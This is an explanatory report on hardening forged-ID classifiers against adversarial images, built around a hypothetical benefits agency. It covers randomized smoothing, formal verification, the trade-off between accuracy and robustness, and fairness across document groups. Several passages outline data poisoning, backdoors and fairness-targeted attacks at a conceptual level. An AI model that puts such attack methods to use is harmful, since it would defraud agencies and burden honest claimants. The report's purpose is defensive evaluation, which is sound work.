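Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain certified robustness. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the vote only slightly, so the answer stays the same if the majority is large enough.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change within a radius of

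*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

The noise has standard deviation *σ*, measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. *p*_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and *p*_B is the share that get the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies of a forged card come out as "forged", so *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

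The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 steps out of 255 to one value, or about 16 steps each to 100 values. Spread over all three million colour values in a million-pixel image, it covers less than a tenth of a step each. Blurring a card would normally far exceed the radius. The proof also covers only whether the answer changes, so a forgery that the classifier wrongly passes can have a certificate too.

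Stronger noise extends the radius but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with clean accuracy of 67%, and 12% at a radius of 3, with clean accuracy of 44%. Accuracy could fall more for forgeries, because noise may hide the faint traces of editing that the classifier relies on.

Smoothing also takes computing time. Certifying one ImageNet image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At that speed, certifying the 500 test forgeries would take about 15 hours. Classifying an image without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time.

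An attacker can bring the vote close to a tie and make the system decline to decide. The benefits agency could send those claims to a caseworker, so that a forger would gain nothing. But if the system declined to decide 12% of the 9,500 genuine claims, another 1,140 claims would need a caseworker.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves robustness from the model's own arithmetic instead of from random samples. For the toy classifier introduced at the start, a one-line proof shows that changing each measurement by up to 0.05 cannot lower the forged card's score below 0.51, which is still above the threshold of 0.50.

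Some verifiers calculate a range of possible values for each layer of a neural network in turn. The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation includes combinations of values that no real image could produce. The final range may cross the threshold even though no successful attack exists. Cohen and colleagues call such methods conservative because they sometimes fail to certify a safe image but never certify an unsafe one. Exact methods avoid this problem but take much more computation. As of 2019, nobody had shown them working on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes.

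Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cost, scale and the limited range of operations that verifiers support were still obstacles to formal verification. They add that other fields mostly use formal methods where regulations require them, and that verifiers would have to keep up with rapid changes to an AI system's code. An agency is therefore more likely to get a useful proof for a small model that processes a few form fields than for one that processes photographs.

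### Cleaning and tracing training data

Poisoning needs different defences, because a model that resists altered images can still have learned from bad data. A developer can try to remove poisoned examples before training. Vassilev and colleagues describe one method that leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Other methods look for outliers or suspicious clusters.

These filters work best when poisoned data look unusual. Vassilev (2025) warns in the conference slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that it is impossible to tell bad data from good where their distributions overlap. A forgery that staff accepted and filed as "genuine" is likely to fall in that overlap. A strict filter could also discard genuine but rare documents, such as old or foreign cards, and leave the model worse at recognising them.

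An agency can also train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Suppose it trains 21 models and 16 of them vote to flag a card. A poisoner would have to change six votes to get the card through, which means tampering with at least six parts of the data. But each model learns from fewer examples and may be less accurate.

Tracing means recording where data came from and whether anyone has changed them. Vassilev recommends listing the source of each dataset and model with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since somebody approved it, but not that it was clean then. The benefits agency should therefore also record who closed each claim and keep the claim out of the training data until a second check confirms the result.

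Tracing matters even more for backdoors because, as Vassilev notes, people cannot tell anything about a model's behaviour from its parameters. He recommends scanning downloaded models before use. Some file formats allow hidden code to run when a file is opened. A scan may find that code, but it cannot reliably find a trigger the model has learned.

### Measures around the model

An agency that cannot retrain a purchased classifier can still change how people use it, most simply by limiting retries.

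The test results from the invented case suggest that tightening the portal's limit to one image per claim would let the classifier catch at least 360 forgeries instead of 300, without any change to the model. A forger would have to choose a single method. Images tuned on a substitute model got 115 extra forgeries through, on top of the 25 that pass unaltered, so at most 140 would pass. But an honest claimant whose photograph came out too dark would need a caseworker or an appointment instead of a second try. The agency would also still have to link accounts belonging to the same forger.

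A second source of evidence helps most when a forger has to defeat it separately. For example, the agency could check the document number against the issuing authority's register, which photo editing would not change. This check would disadvantage people whose records are missing or out of date, such as someone who has recently changed their name.

Feeding both kinds of evidence into one model may not give the same protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that models combining several kinds of input, such as images and text, can fail when an attacker changes only one of them. Training on clean data did not seem to make these models more robust, and adversarial training can become too expensive as the number of combinations grows. A separate register check that can stop a claim on its own avoids this weakness.

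Human review can catch some of the model's mistakes, but only in the cases people see. The agency therefore needs caseworkers to review a random sample of the documents the model passes, as well as the ones it flags.

### How much accuracy robustness costs

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to build a network that classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under their strongest attack. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues observed in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021) that every defence proposed until then had reduced accuracy on clean images. In their examples, another form of adversarial training reduced this accuracy from 95.6% to 90.0%, and a randomised defence reduced it from 88% to 80%.

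*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the most complete recent figures. It compares 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. Bunzel's main complaint is that research papers report a robust model's clean accuracy without an ordinary model's score for comparison, so a buyer can't tell how much accuracy they would lose by using the defence. The last column below compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design.

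| Images and limit on changes | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss against an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to a radius of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel by up to 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel by up to 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

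Only two robust models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the comparisons. When he left those out, the average losses ranged from 4 to 14 points.

The models in these benchmarks sort objects into 10, 100 or 1,000 classes, and the loss was largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100. An agency can't assume the same percentages apply to a classifier that chooses between "genuine" and "forged", but it can ask its supplier to run the same comparison on identity documents, with and without hardening.

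### Whether the conflict is inherent

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some kinds of data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In its example, one strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features are each only slightly related to the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average shift of 0.03 towards the correct label and a standard deviation of 1, their average points to the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes their average point to the wrong label just as often.

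If the strong sign is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean error rate is *e*, then

attacked accuracy ≤ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *e*

For *p* = 0.95, the limit on attacked accuracy is 19 × *e*. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% attacked accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong sign has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

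The limit exists because a forged card with a correct strong sign and altered weak signs looks the same as an unaltered genuine card whose strong sign is wrong. The classifier must therefore give both the same answer. To get from 95% to 99% clean accuracy, it has to pass most of those genuine cards, so it also passes the altered forgeries. More data would not help it tell them apart.

Tsipras and colleagues chose this example because it makes the conflict unavoidable, so it does not prove that the same conflict arises with identity documents. They also found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. An agency with few known forgeries to train on might therefore lose less accuracy than the benchmarks suggest.

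Other researchers think better methods can reduce the conflict. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) analyse a different kind of artificial data, for which enough extra unlabelled examples can close the theoretical gap between ordinary and robust error. They also found that, for training images near the boundary between classes, the size of the changes made to the images affected clean accuracy but had little effect on robustness. They therefore made smaller changes to those images and added a new training term. On one CIFAR-10 network, this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under a strong attack from 46.74% to 47.94%. These gains are small, and clean accuracy is still about nine percentage points below the 93.02% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary network of that design.

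More data can also help. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that researchers have used unlabelled images to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that extra computing power alone was an inefficient way to gain robustness because electricity use and emissions rose quickly. Adding artificial training images gave much better returns.

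The quality of training data may matter more than the amount. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 image models. On average, ten times more training data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. The attacks included noise, masks and changes of style, which are closer to a forger's simple edits than to a gradient-based attack.

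*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should rely on signs with a stable causal link to the outcome. For example, if most forgeries in the training data came through one scanner, a classifier might learn to recognise the scanner. Removing that shortcut could improve accuracy on new documents and give forgers less to exploit. In a simulation of hospital readmissions, methods that used causal knowledge improved fairness, privacy and robustness together. But this was a single artificial example, and it tested robustness to a new hospital, not to an attacker. A forger can also remove signs that forgery does cause, such as rough edges around a photograph.

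Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can shrink considerably. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison at 8 steps scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% in 2017. It is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. An agency can reasonably expect hardened models to improve, but it should plan for some loss of accuracy in any it buys now.

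### Comparing options on a Pareto front

Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on a Pareto plot, with accuracy on one axis and adversarial robustness on the other. The agency can reject a defence if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The defences that remain form the Pareto front.

The plot does not show which option on the front is best. Vassilev and colleagues write that in most cases there is "no mathematically best trade-off", and they leave organisations to set priorities for each system and use. The benefits agency would have to weigh the harm of a wrongful payment against the harm of delaying an honest claim.

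The agency has three measures to compare. Suppose it hardens the classifier by training it on altered forgeries, and testers design new attacks against the hardened version.

| Measure | Original classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered forgeries caught, out of 500 | 475 (95%) | 465 (93%) |
| Altered forgeries caught, out of 500 | 300 (60%) | 400 (80%) |
| Genuine claims flagged, out of 9,500 | 220 (2.3%) | 390 (4.1%) |

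Neither version is better on every measure, so both could be on the front. But the agency should also test the original classifier with a lower threshold. With the threshold low enough to flag 390 genuine claims, the original would still catch at least 475 unaltered forgeries. If it also caught 400 altered forgeries, the hardened classifier would have no advantage and the agency could reject it.

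### When hardening is worthwhile

If no forger altered an image, hardening would only make things worse. Let *q* be the share of forgers who attack the classifier by altering their images. Out of 500 forgeries, the two versions catch

- original: 475 × (1 − *q*) + 300 × *q* = 475 − 175*q*
- hardened: 465 × (1 − *q*) + 400 × *q* = 465 − 65*q*

The hardened version catches more forgeries when 110*q* is greater than 10, so *q* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If half of the forgers attack, the original catches 387.5 forgeries on average and the hardened version catches 432.5, or 45 more. But the hardened version also flags 170 more genuine claimants, almost four for each extra forgery caught. In total, caseworkers would have about 35% more flagged documents to review.

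The 9% figure is uncertain because it depends on a difference of only ten unaltered forgeries. Even if the hardened version caught none that the original missed, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 16. If the gain on altered forgeries stays at 100, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

Samsinger and colleagues made a similar calculation from the 2017 CIFAR-10 results and found that the hardened network was better overall only if attackers had altered more than about 17% of the images. They counted every error equally. On that basis, hardening would never be worthwhile in the benefits case, because even if every forger attacked, the original would make 420 errors (200 missed forgeries and 220 false alarms) and the hardened version 490.

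An agency may reasonably decide that missing a forgery is worse than flagging an honest claimant. If it is *k* times worse, hardening is worthwhile when

*k* × (110*q* − 10) > 170

If half of the forgers attack, hardening is worthwhile only when *k* is above about 3.8. At the $13,000 per successful claim estimated from the California wig case, the average false alarm would have to cause less than about $3,400 of harm. That harm includes staff time and the effects of a late payment, and the average does not show who bears it.

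The result also depends on how common forgery is. If only 1% of 10,000 claims contained forged documents and half of the forgers attacked, hardening would catch 9 more forgeries and flag about 177 more genuine claimants. If half of all claims were forged, it would catch 450 more forgeries and flag about 90 more genuine claimants.

Forgers may also change their behaviour in response to a defence. Samsinger and colleagues model attackers who weigh the expected reward against the cost of an attack. With the original classifier, altering the images raises a forger's chance of success from 5% to 40%, which adds about $4,550 to the expected reward from a $13,000 claim. With the hardened version, it raises the chance from 7% to 20%, which adds about $1,690. The smaller gain might discourage a forger who has to pay for a professional morph, but not one who can blur a photograph for free.

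The agency can estimate *q* from the forgeries it catches, as long as caseworkers can recognise altered images and the estimate is corrected for the altered images that escape. If half of all forgers alter their images, then going by the test results, only about 39% of the forgeries caught by the original classifier will be altered. At the break-even point, where 9% of forgers alter their images, the figure is about 6%. If altered images made up clearly more than 6% of the forgeries caught, the agency could expect hardening to catch more forgeries, and would then have to decide whether that justified the extra false alarms.

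## Checking that errors and protection are fair across groups

In the hypothetical example, the hardened classifier catches 100 more altered forgeries but also flags 170 more genuine claimants. These totals do not show which groups the 170 belong to. Suppose the agency divides the 9,500 genuine claimants in its test set into group A, who hold domestic identity documents, and group B, who hold foreign ones.

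| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claimants | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| False alarms, original classifier | 160 (2%) | 60 (4%) |
| False alarms, hardened classifier | 240 (3%) | 150 (10%) |
| Added false alarms | 80 | 90 |

Group B makes up 16% of genuine claimants and receives 53% of the false alarms added by hardening. The overall false alarm rate rises only from 2.3% to 4.1%, but one in ten genuine claimants in group B now has to wait for a caseworker. The gap between the groups is unlikely to have widened by chance, since its 95% interval is about 1 to 3 percentage points before hardening and 5.4 to 8.6 points after.

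A system can become unfair in several ways, each of which needs its own test. A defence may add more errors for one group, forgers may find one group's documents easier to get past the model, or somebody may deliberately make the model unfair.

### Two kinds of equality

Equal false alarm rates mean that the classifier flags the same share of genuine documents in every group:

P(flagged | genuine, group A) = P(flagged | genuine, group B)

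Equal attacked detection means that the classifier catches the same share of forgeries in every group after a forger has altered them within the attack budget:

P(flagged after alteration | forged, group A) = P(flagged after alteration | forged, group B)

A forgery belongs to the group whose documents it imitates. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a similar pair of goals for image classes, equalized accuracy and equalized robustness.

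A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other, because false alarms are measured on genuine documents and detection is measured on forgeries. Suppose 425 of the 500 test forgeries imitate group A's documents and 75 imitate group B's. If the hardened classifier catches 340 of group A's forgeries and 60 of group B's after alteration, it detects 80% in both groups. It meets the standard of equal attacked detection but fails the other, because its false alarm rates are 3% for group A and 10% for group B.

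The agency could raise the threshold for group B until the classifier flagged only 45 of its 1,500 genuine documents, which would make the false alarm rate 3% in both groups. More forgeries of foreign documents would then pass. If the classifier caught 42 of the 75 forgeries in group B instead of 60, its detection rate there would fall to 56%, and the groups would have equal false alarm rates but unequal protection.

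Overall detection would fall only from 80% to 76% if forgers kept using the same mix of documents. But they would have a reason to switch to foreign documents, because a forged one would now succeed 44% of the time instead of 20%. On a $13,000 claim, that adds about $3,100 to the expected reward. If every forger switched, overall detection would drop to 56%.

### Groups that are easier to attack

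The toy classifier with two measurements shows how one group can be more exposed than another. It flags any score of 0.50 or more, and a forger who changes both measurements by 0.07 lowers the score by 0.07. That is enough to get a forged foreign card that scores 0.56 past the classifier, but a forged domestic card that scores 0.64 is still flagged. The classifier flags both cards before anyone alters them, so a test of clean performance would show no difference.

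Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term "robustness bias" for cases where a classifier is easier to attack for one group than for another. In their simplest example, a classifier labels every point correctly, but an attacker who can alter inputs by up to a fixed amount can change its answer for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. A second classifier is just as accurate, but the same attacker can change its answer for only 30% of each subgroup, so comparing the two on accuracy would give no reason to prefer either.

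To measure the bias, Nanda and colleagues calculate the share of each group that the model classifies correctly and that is more than a distance *τ* from the boundary between classes. They repeat this for many values of *τ*. If the share falls faster for one group as *τ* grows, that group is easier to attack. Calculating the exact distance is infeasible for a large neural network, so they estimate it in two ways. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary can't be farther away than the altered image. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, although strictly only for the smoothed version of the model.

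They applied these methods to networks trained to predict a person's age group using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, sex and race. In every fully trained network, photographs of Black people tended to lie closer to the boundary than other photographs, and photographs of Asian people tended to lie farther away. Other gaps varied between networks, so a result for one product does not carry over to another.

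The measuring method also affects which group appears more vulnerable. Nanda and colleagues checked attacks and smoothing against a direct calculation on a simple model, using 151 groupings of their data. The attacks correctly identified the more vulnerable side in 125 groupings, and smoothing in 101. An assessor who has only smoothing results should be cautious about ranking a group as weakest.

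Unlike much of this research, the UTKFace results are about groups of people, but they aren't about identity checks. Nanda and colleagues call predicting age from a face a flawed task. Their attacks also made tiny changes that relied on full knowledge of the model, which the forger in the benefits case does not have.

#### Impostors who resemble their victims

A face matcher can also accept an impostor who has done no image editing, because it has more trouble telling two people apart when they are of similar age and the same sex and race. Biometric Update reports that in the first round of DHS's remote identity tests, impostors who matched their victim's demographics were ten times as successful as random ones. Its *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in 2025 such impostors raised the false match rate 11-fold on the median system, and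 only seven of 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level.

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts one in 10,000 random pairs of faces. A thief who tries their own face against 1,000 stolen identities has about a 10% chance of at least one match, if the errors are independent. If the matcher's error rate is 11 times as high, the chance is about 67%. A test that pairs impostors with victims at random therefore greatly understates the risk. The DHS figures combine all groups, so they do not show whether members of some groups are easier to impersonate than others.

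#### Whether missed attacks count as unfairness

Not everyone agrees that a fairness test should count missed attacks. *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Facial Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a paper by the vendor ID R&D, argues that missed attacks are irrelevant to bias because the attacker is not a genuine person and so suffers no discrimination.

That is true of the attacker, but the person whose identity is stolen also bears some of the harm. If forgeries of group B's documents pass more easily, more of that harm falls on people in group B. The vendor's argument is stronger when the forger has invented the identity, because the loss then falls on the public. Even so, an agency that discovers a series of forged foreign documents may become more suspicious of honest people with genuine foreign documents.

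### Defences that cost one group more

The best-known evidence that a defence can increase errors more for some classes than for others comes from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Xu and colleagues trained the same network design on it with and without adversarial training, using equal numbers of images in each class. The table shows the share of images misclassified in the two hardest and two easiest classes.

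| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The attack succeeded on every image when the network had only ordinary training. For cars, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and stopped 65.7% of attacks. Cats had both the largest drop in clean accuracy, at 23.5 points, and the least protection, with only 17.3% of attacks stopped.

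In Xu and colleagues' results, the error rate for cats was already six times that for cars after ordinary training, though they describe the gap as negligible. After adversarial training the ratio is still about six, but the difference has grown from 9.5 percentage points to 28.7. The defence therefore made the network less fair as measured by the difference, though not by the ratio. In the benefits case both measures get worse, since group B's false alarm rate rises from twice group A's to more than three times, and the difference rises from two percentage points to seven.

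Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, also found gaps between classes after ordinary training, and the gaps were usually larger after adversarial training. The same classes tended to be weak across network designs, and changing the training settings made little difference. They suspect the cause lies in the data, where classes such as cats and dogs share many features. If that also holds for documents, buying a different type of network would help group B less than improving the training images.

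#### Why hard cases get harder

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two classes of equal size, one more spread out than the other. For example, a single measurement might average −2 in the compact class and +2 in the spread-out class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The most accurate cut-off is then −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one.

If an attacker moves every measurement by 1 towards the other class, the best cut-off is +0.24. On unaltered inputs, this cut-off misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 18.9% of the spread-out one. The attack brings the two averages closer together, and most of the points between them then belong to the compact class. Training against the attack therefore moves the cut-off away from the compact class.

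This result is about classes, which are the different answers a model can give, such as "cat" and "car". Honest claimants in groups A and B should all get the same answer, "genuine". But the mechanism could also apply to groups if one group's documents vary more than the other's. Foreign documents probably vary more than domestic ones because they come from many authorities, and the training set may contain only a few of each design.

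In this invented example, a lower threshold probably does not explain the whole rise in false alarms. If the scores of genuine documents follow normal curves with the same spread in both groups, lowering the threshold enough to raise group A's false alarm rate from 2% to 3% would raise group B's from 4% to about 6%. The hardened classifier's rate for group B is 10%, so it has probably also become worse at recognising genuine foreign documents.

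On the same assumption, the agency could lower the original classifier's threshold until it flagged 390 genuine claimants, the same number as the hardened version. About 289 of them would be in group A and 101 in group B. Group B would bear about a quarter of the added false alarms, compared with more than half under the hardened version. Fairness is therefore another reason to test the original classifier at a lower threshold before adopting the hardened one.

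#### Repairs since 2021

Xu and colleagues proposed a fix that limits how far any class's error can exceed the average. It splits the error under attack into two parts. For cats, the 82.7% is made up of 34.8% that the model gets wrong even without an attack and 47.9% that it gets wrong only after someone alters the image. The developer can then work on each part separately, whereas giving cats more weight overall would affect both.

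Many variations followed. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), some methods change the strength of the training attack for each class, and another focuses on the class with the worst results. But *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers* gave the weaker classes more weight in training and found that the fairer models were less accurate and less robust.

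*FERD* (2025) still describes large differences between classes as an inevitable result of making a model more robust overall. *GF-Score* (2026) points out that most of the repairs change how a developer trains a model, so they don't help someone who has to judge a finished one. Its method measures the gaps in an existing model without retraining or attacking it. A buyer could find that useful, but the method compares classes, so someone would first have to adapt it to groups of people.

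### When a fairness fix makes attacks easier

Making a model fairer can also make it less secure, as the higher threshold for group B did. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) attributes this to the distance between inputs and the model's decision boundary. A rule that forces equal results may move the boundary closer to some inputs, so smaller changes can push them across it. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) found so many such trade-offs among fairness methods that it calls them inevitable. It says researchers should disclose any robustness their methods lose.

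"Inevitable" seems too strong, because in Nanda and colleagues' simplest example, a different boundary protected both subgroups equally without any loss of accuracy. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) cites FairSWAP, which adds modified images to the training data, as evidence that face checks can improve across demographic groups without becoming less accurate overall. That evidence is about accuracy in spotting spoofs and does not show how well such a system would resist an adaptive attack.

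The disagreement arises partly because different fixes have different effects. Changing a threshold trades false alarms for missed forgeries, whereas better training data can reduce both. Binkyte and colleagues would also apply their causal approach to fairness, by removing only the signals that produce unfair treatment. If the classifier had learned to treat an unfamiliar layout as a sign of forgery, removing that signal would help group B and might reduce security only slightly.

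### Attacks that aim to make a model unfair

A saboteur could poison the training data so that the model errs mainly on one group, and overall accuracy would barely change. If an attack tripled group B's false alarms from 60 to 180, the original classifier's accuracy on the 10,000 test claims would fall by 1.2 points. Attacking a small group also takes fewer poisoned examples. In a training set of the same size and mix as the test set, 75 wrongly labelled documents would be 5% of the genuine foreign documents but less than 1% of the whole set.

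Researchers have shown that poisoning a model's training data can harm particular groups. Solans, Biggio and Castillo, in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), used gradients to design training examples that widen the differences in how a model treats different groups. The attack also worked when they designed it on a substitute for the target model. Jagielski and colleagues, in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), made models fail on a chosen part of the population. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, so the victims would be honest people submitting ordinary documents.

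An attacker can also target a model's fairness while the model is in use. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) studies attacks on disparate impact, a measure that compares how often different groups receive the favourable decision. Its experiments use data on income, reoffending and credit, and photographs of celebrities. They combine adversarial training with fairness corrections applied before, during or after training. They also include ordinary attacks on accuracy, because a model that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand the other.

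In the benefits case, someone attacking fairness in this way would have to alter other people's uploads. A forger controls only their own uploads, but a company that files claims for clients, or a tampered phone app, could alter many people's images.

More simply, an attacker could flood the portal with crude forgeries of one country's documents. Suppose the training set holds 1,500 genuine foreign documents and 75 forged ones, so about 5% are forgeries. If the agency retrains on another 500 crude forgeries, the share rises to about 28%, and the model may learn to treat all foreign documents as suspect. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because every label would be correct.

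The agency can guard against these attacks by keeping a set of verified genuine documents from each group, out of reach of the people and systems that supply training data. After each retraining, it can run the old and new models on that set and investigate any jump in one group's false alarms. It can also limit how much of the new training data comes from a single source or period. Saboteurs rank below impostors in the agency's threat model, but comparing the models takes little effort and also catches accidental harm. A supplier can manipulate its explanations to hide bias, so they can't replace this comparison.

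### What government tests report by group

Public tests give much more information about false alarms by group than about missed attacks. The largest detailed study is *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for US federal agencies. From August 2023 to April 2024, the study recruited 3,991 people to photograph their identity cards and faces on their own phones and submit the pictures to five commercial products.

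Fatima and colleagues compared false rejections by age, gender, race and skin tone. With so many groups, a few will look unusual by chance, so the researchers resampled the participants 1,000 times for each product. Each time, they recorded the largest chance deviation in any group, and they used the results to set a single margin of error for that product. They called a product inequitable if any group fell outside the margin.

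The product nicknamed Marmot rejected 10.5% of genuine users, and no group's rate fell outside the margin of 4.5 points. Dingo rejected 15.8%, with a margin of 5.5 points, but its rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin tones were above the upper limit of 21.3%. Wombat rejected 14.6% overall, and its rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants was unusually low. Hedgehog rejected 53.1%, which would make it unusable even if it treated every group alike.

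Groups can have different error rates and still stay within the margin. Badger counted as equitable with an average rejection rate of 14.3% and a margin of 7.9 points, so a group with a 22% rejection rate would not have counted against it. The study also included no attacks, so a product could score well by accepting nearly everyone, including impostors.

Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes a DHS test of both kinds of error with 661 volunteers. The test included six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as blink or turn their head, on two kinds of phone. Older users had significantly more false alarms in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone. Gaps by gender, race and skin tone did not appear consistently. Biometric Update's summary of the test gives error rates of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those 46 and over.

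The same test covered 15 passive systems, which analyse a picture or video without requiring the user to do anything. For each demographic group, one or two systems showed a statistically significant difference. If DHS used the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, chance would produce about 0.75 such results per group on average. An agency should therefore look for the same gap in a second test before rejecting a product on this evidence.

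The information on attacks by group is weaker. DHS published its results under code names, and the vendor Idemia announced that its system had stopped every attack in each gender, race and skin tone group. A perfect record means the system detected attacks equally well across groups in the test, but how much that shows depends on the number of attacks in each group. If one group had only 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. A buyer should ask Idemia for those counts, and whether "group" refers to the tester or to the person whose face the tester imitated.

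#### Groups that a demographic breakdown can miss

Lighting and phone model matter as well as age, sex and race. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin tone with a colour meter, but used their statistical model to compare lighting and capture conditions instead of people. The model predicts that a typical face check that wrongly rejects 1.4% of people in office light would wrongly reject 5.4% in low light. The system that rejected 66% of genuine users in low light on an iPhone 14 rejected only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. People who share a phone model or a badly lit home could therefore be at a disadvantage that a breakdown by race would not reveal.

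Errors can also depend on the document. In DHS's first round, the performance of document checkers varied with the US state that had issued the card. Biometric Update reports that in the 2025 matching test, a couple of systems failed to extract the face from the document more often for some demographic groups than for others. An agency that tested only the classifier would miss a fault in this earlier step.

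### How much a small group can tell

Suppose the original classifier catches 60% of altered forgeries in both groups, or 255 of 425 in group A and 45 of 75 in group B. With 75 independent forgeries, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 75) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points either way. True detection in group B could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%. If the forgeries came from templates of ten cards each, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the 75 would count as only about 20 independent ones, and the margin would be about 21 points.

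The two groups' results are identical, but the difference between them is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 12 points in either direction. A test of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real gap only if the gap is about 17 points or more. The agency would need about 370 forgeries of foreign documents, nearly five times as many as it has, to reduce group B's margin of error to five points.

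Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits should test fairness statistically instead of comparing a single number with a fixed limit. A fixed limit often flags random variation in small groups and can miss a real difference in large ones. Ferrara's method uses one kind of test for large groups and another for small ones, and calculates the smallest gap that the data could reveal. A result below that size is inconclusive, and a report should not present it as a pass.

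A fixed limit can also be applied to the wrong quantity. Under the "four-fifths rule", a US rule of thumb from employment, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The hardened classifier passes 97% of genuine claimants in group A and 90% in group B. The ratio of these rates is 93%, well above the limit, yet genuine claimants in group B are more than three times as likely to be flagged (10% against 3%).

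### What the agency can do

The agency should choose its groups before testing and report both standards for each one, with the number of cases and the margin of error. The document shows the issuing country and the claimant's age but usually not race or skin tone, so the agency may need volunteers who agree to provide that information, as the General Services Administration did. It should also report results for combinations, such as older people with foreign documents, though these groups will be smaller and their results less certain.

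It also needs to set limits before anyone sees the results. For example, it could refuse any version that flags more than 5% of genuine claimants in any group. The original classifier, which flags 4% in group B, would meet that limit, but the hardened one would not. Any minimum for detection under attack should apply to the lower end of the margin of error. A detection rate of 80% measured on 75 forgeries has a range of about 71% to 89%, so the hardened classifier would meet a minimum of 70% for group B but not 75%.

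If a version fails, the developer's best first step is usually to add more genuine foreign documents to the training data, including worn and badly lit ones. The developer can also vary the attack used in training from group to group, as researchers have done from class to class. Testers then have to repeat both the attacks and the false alarm test, because a change that improved the results on one may have worsened them on the other.

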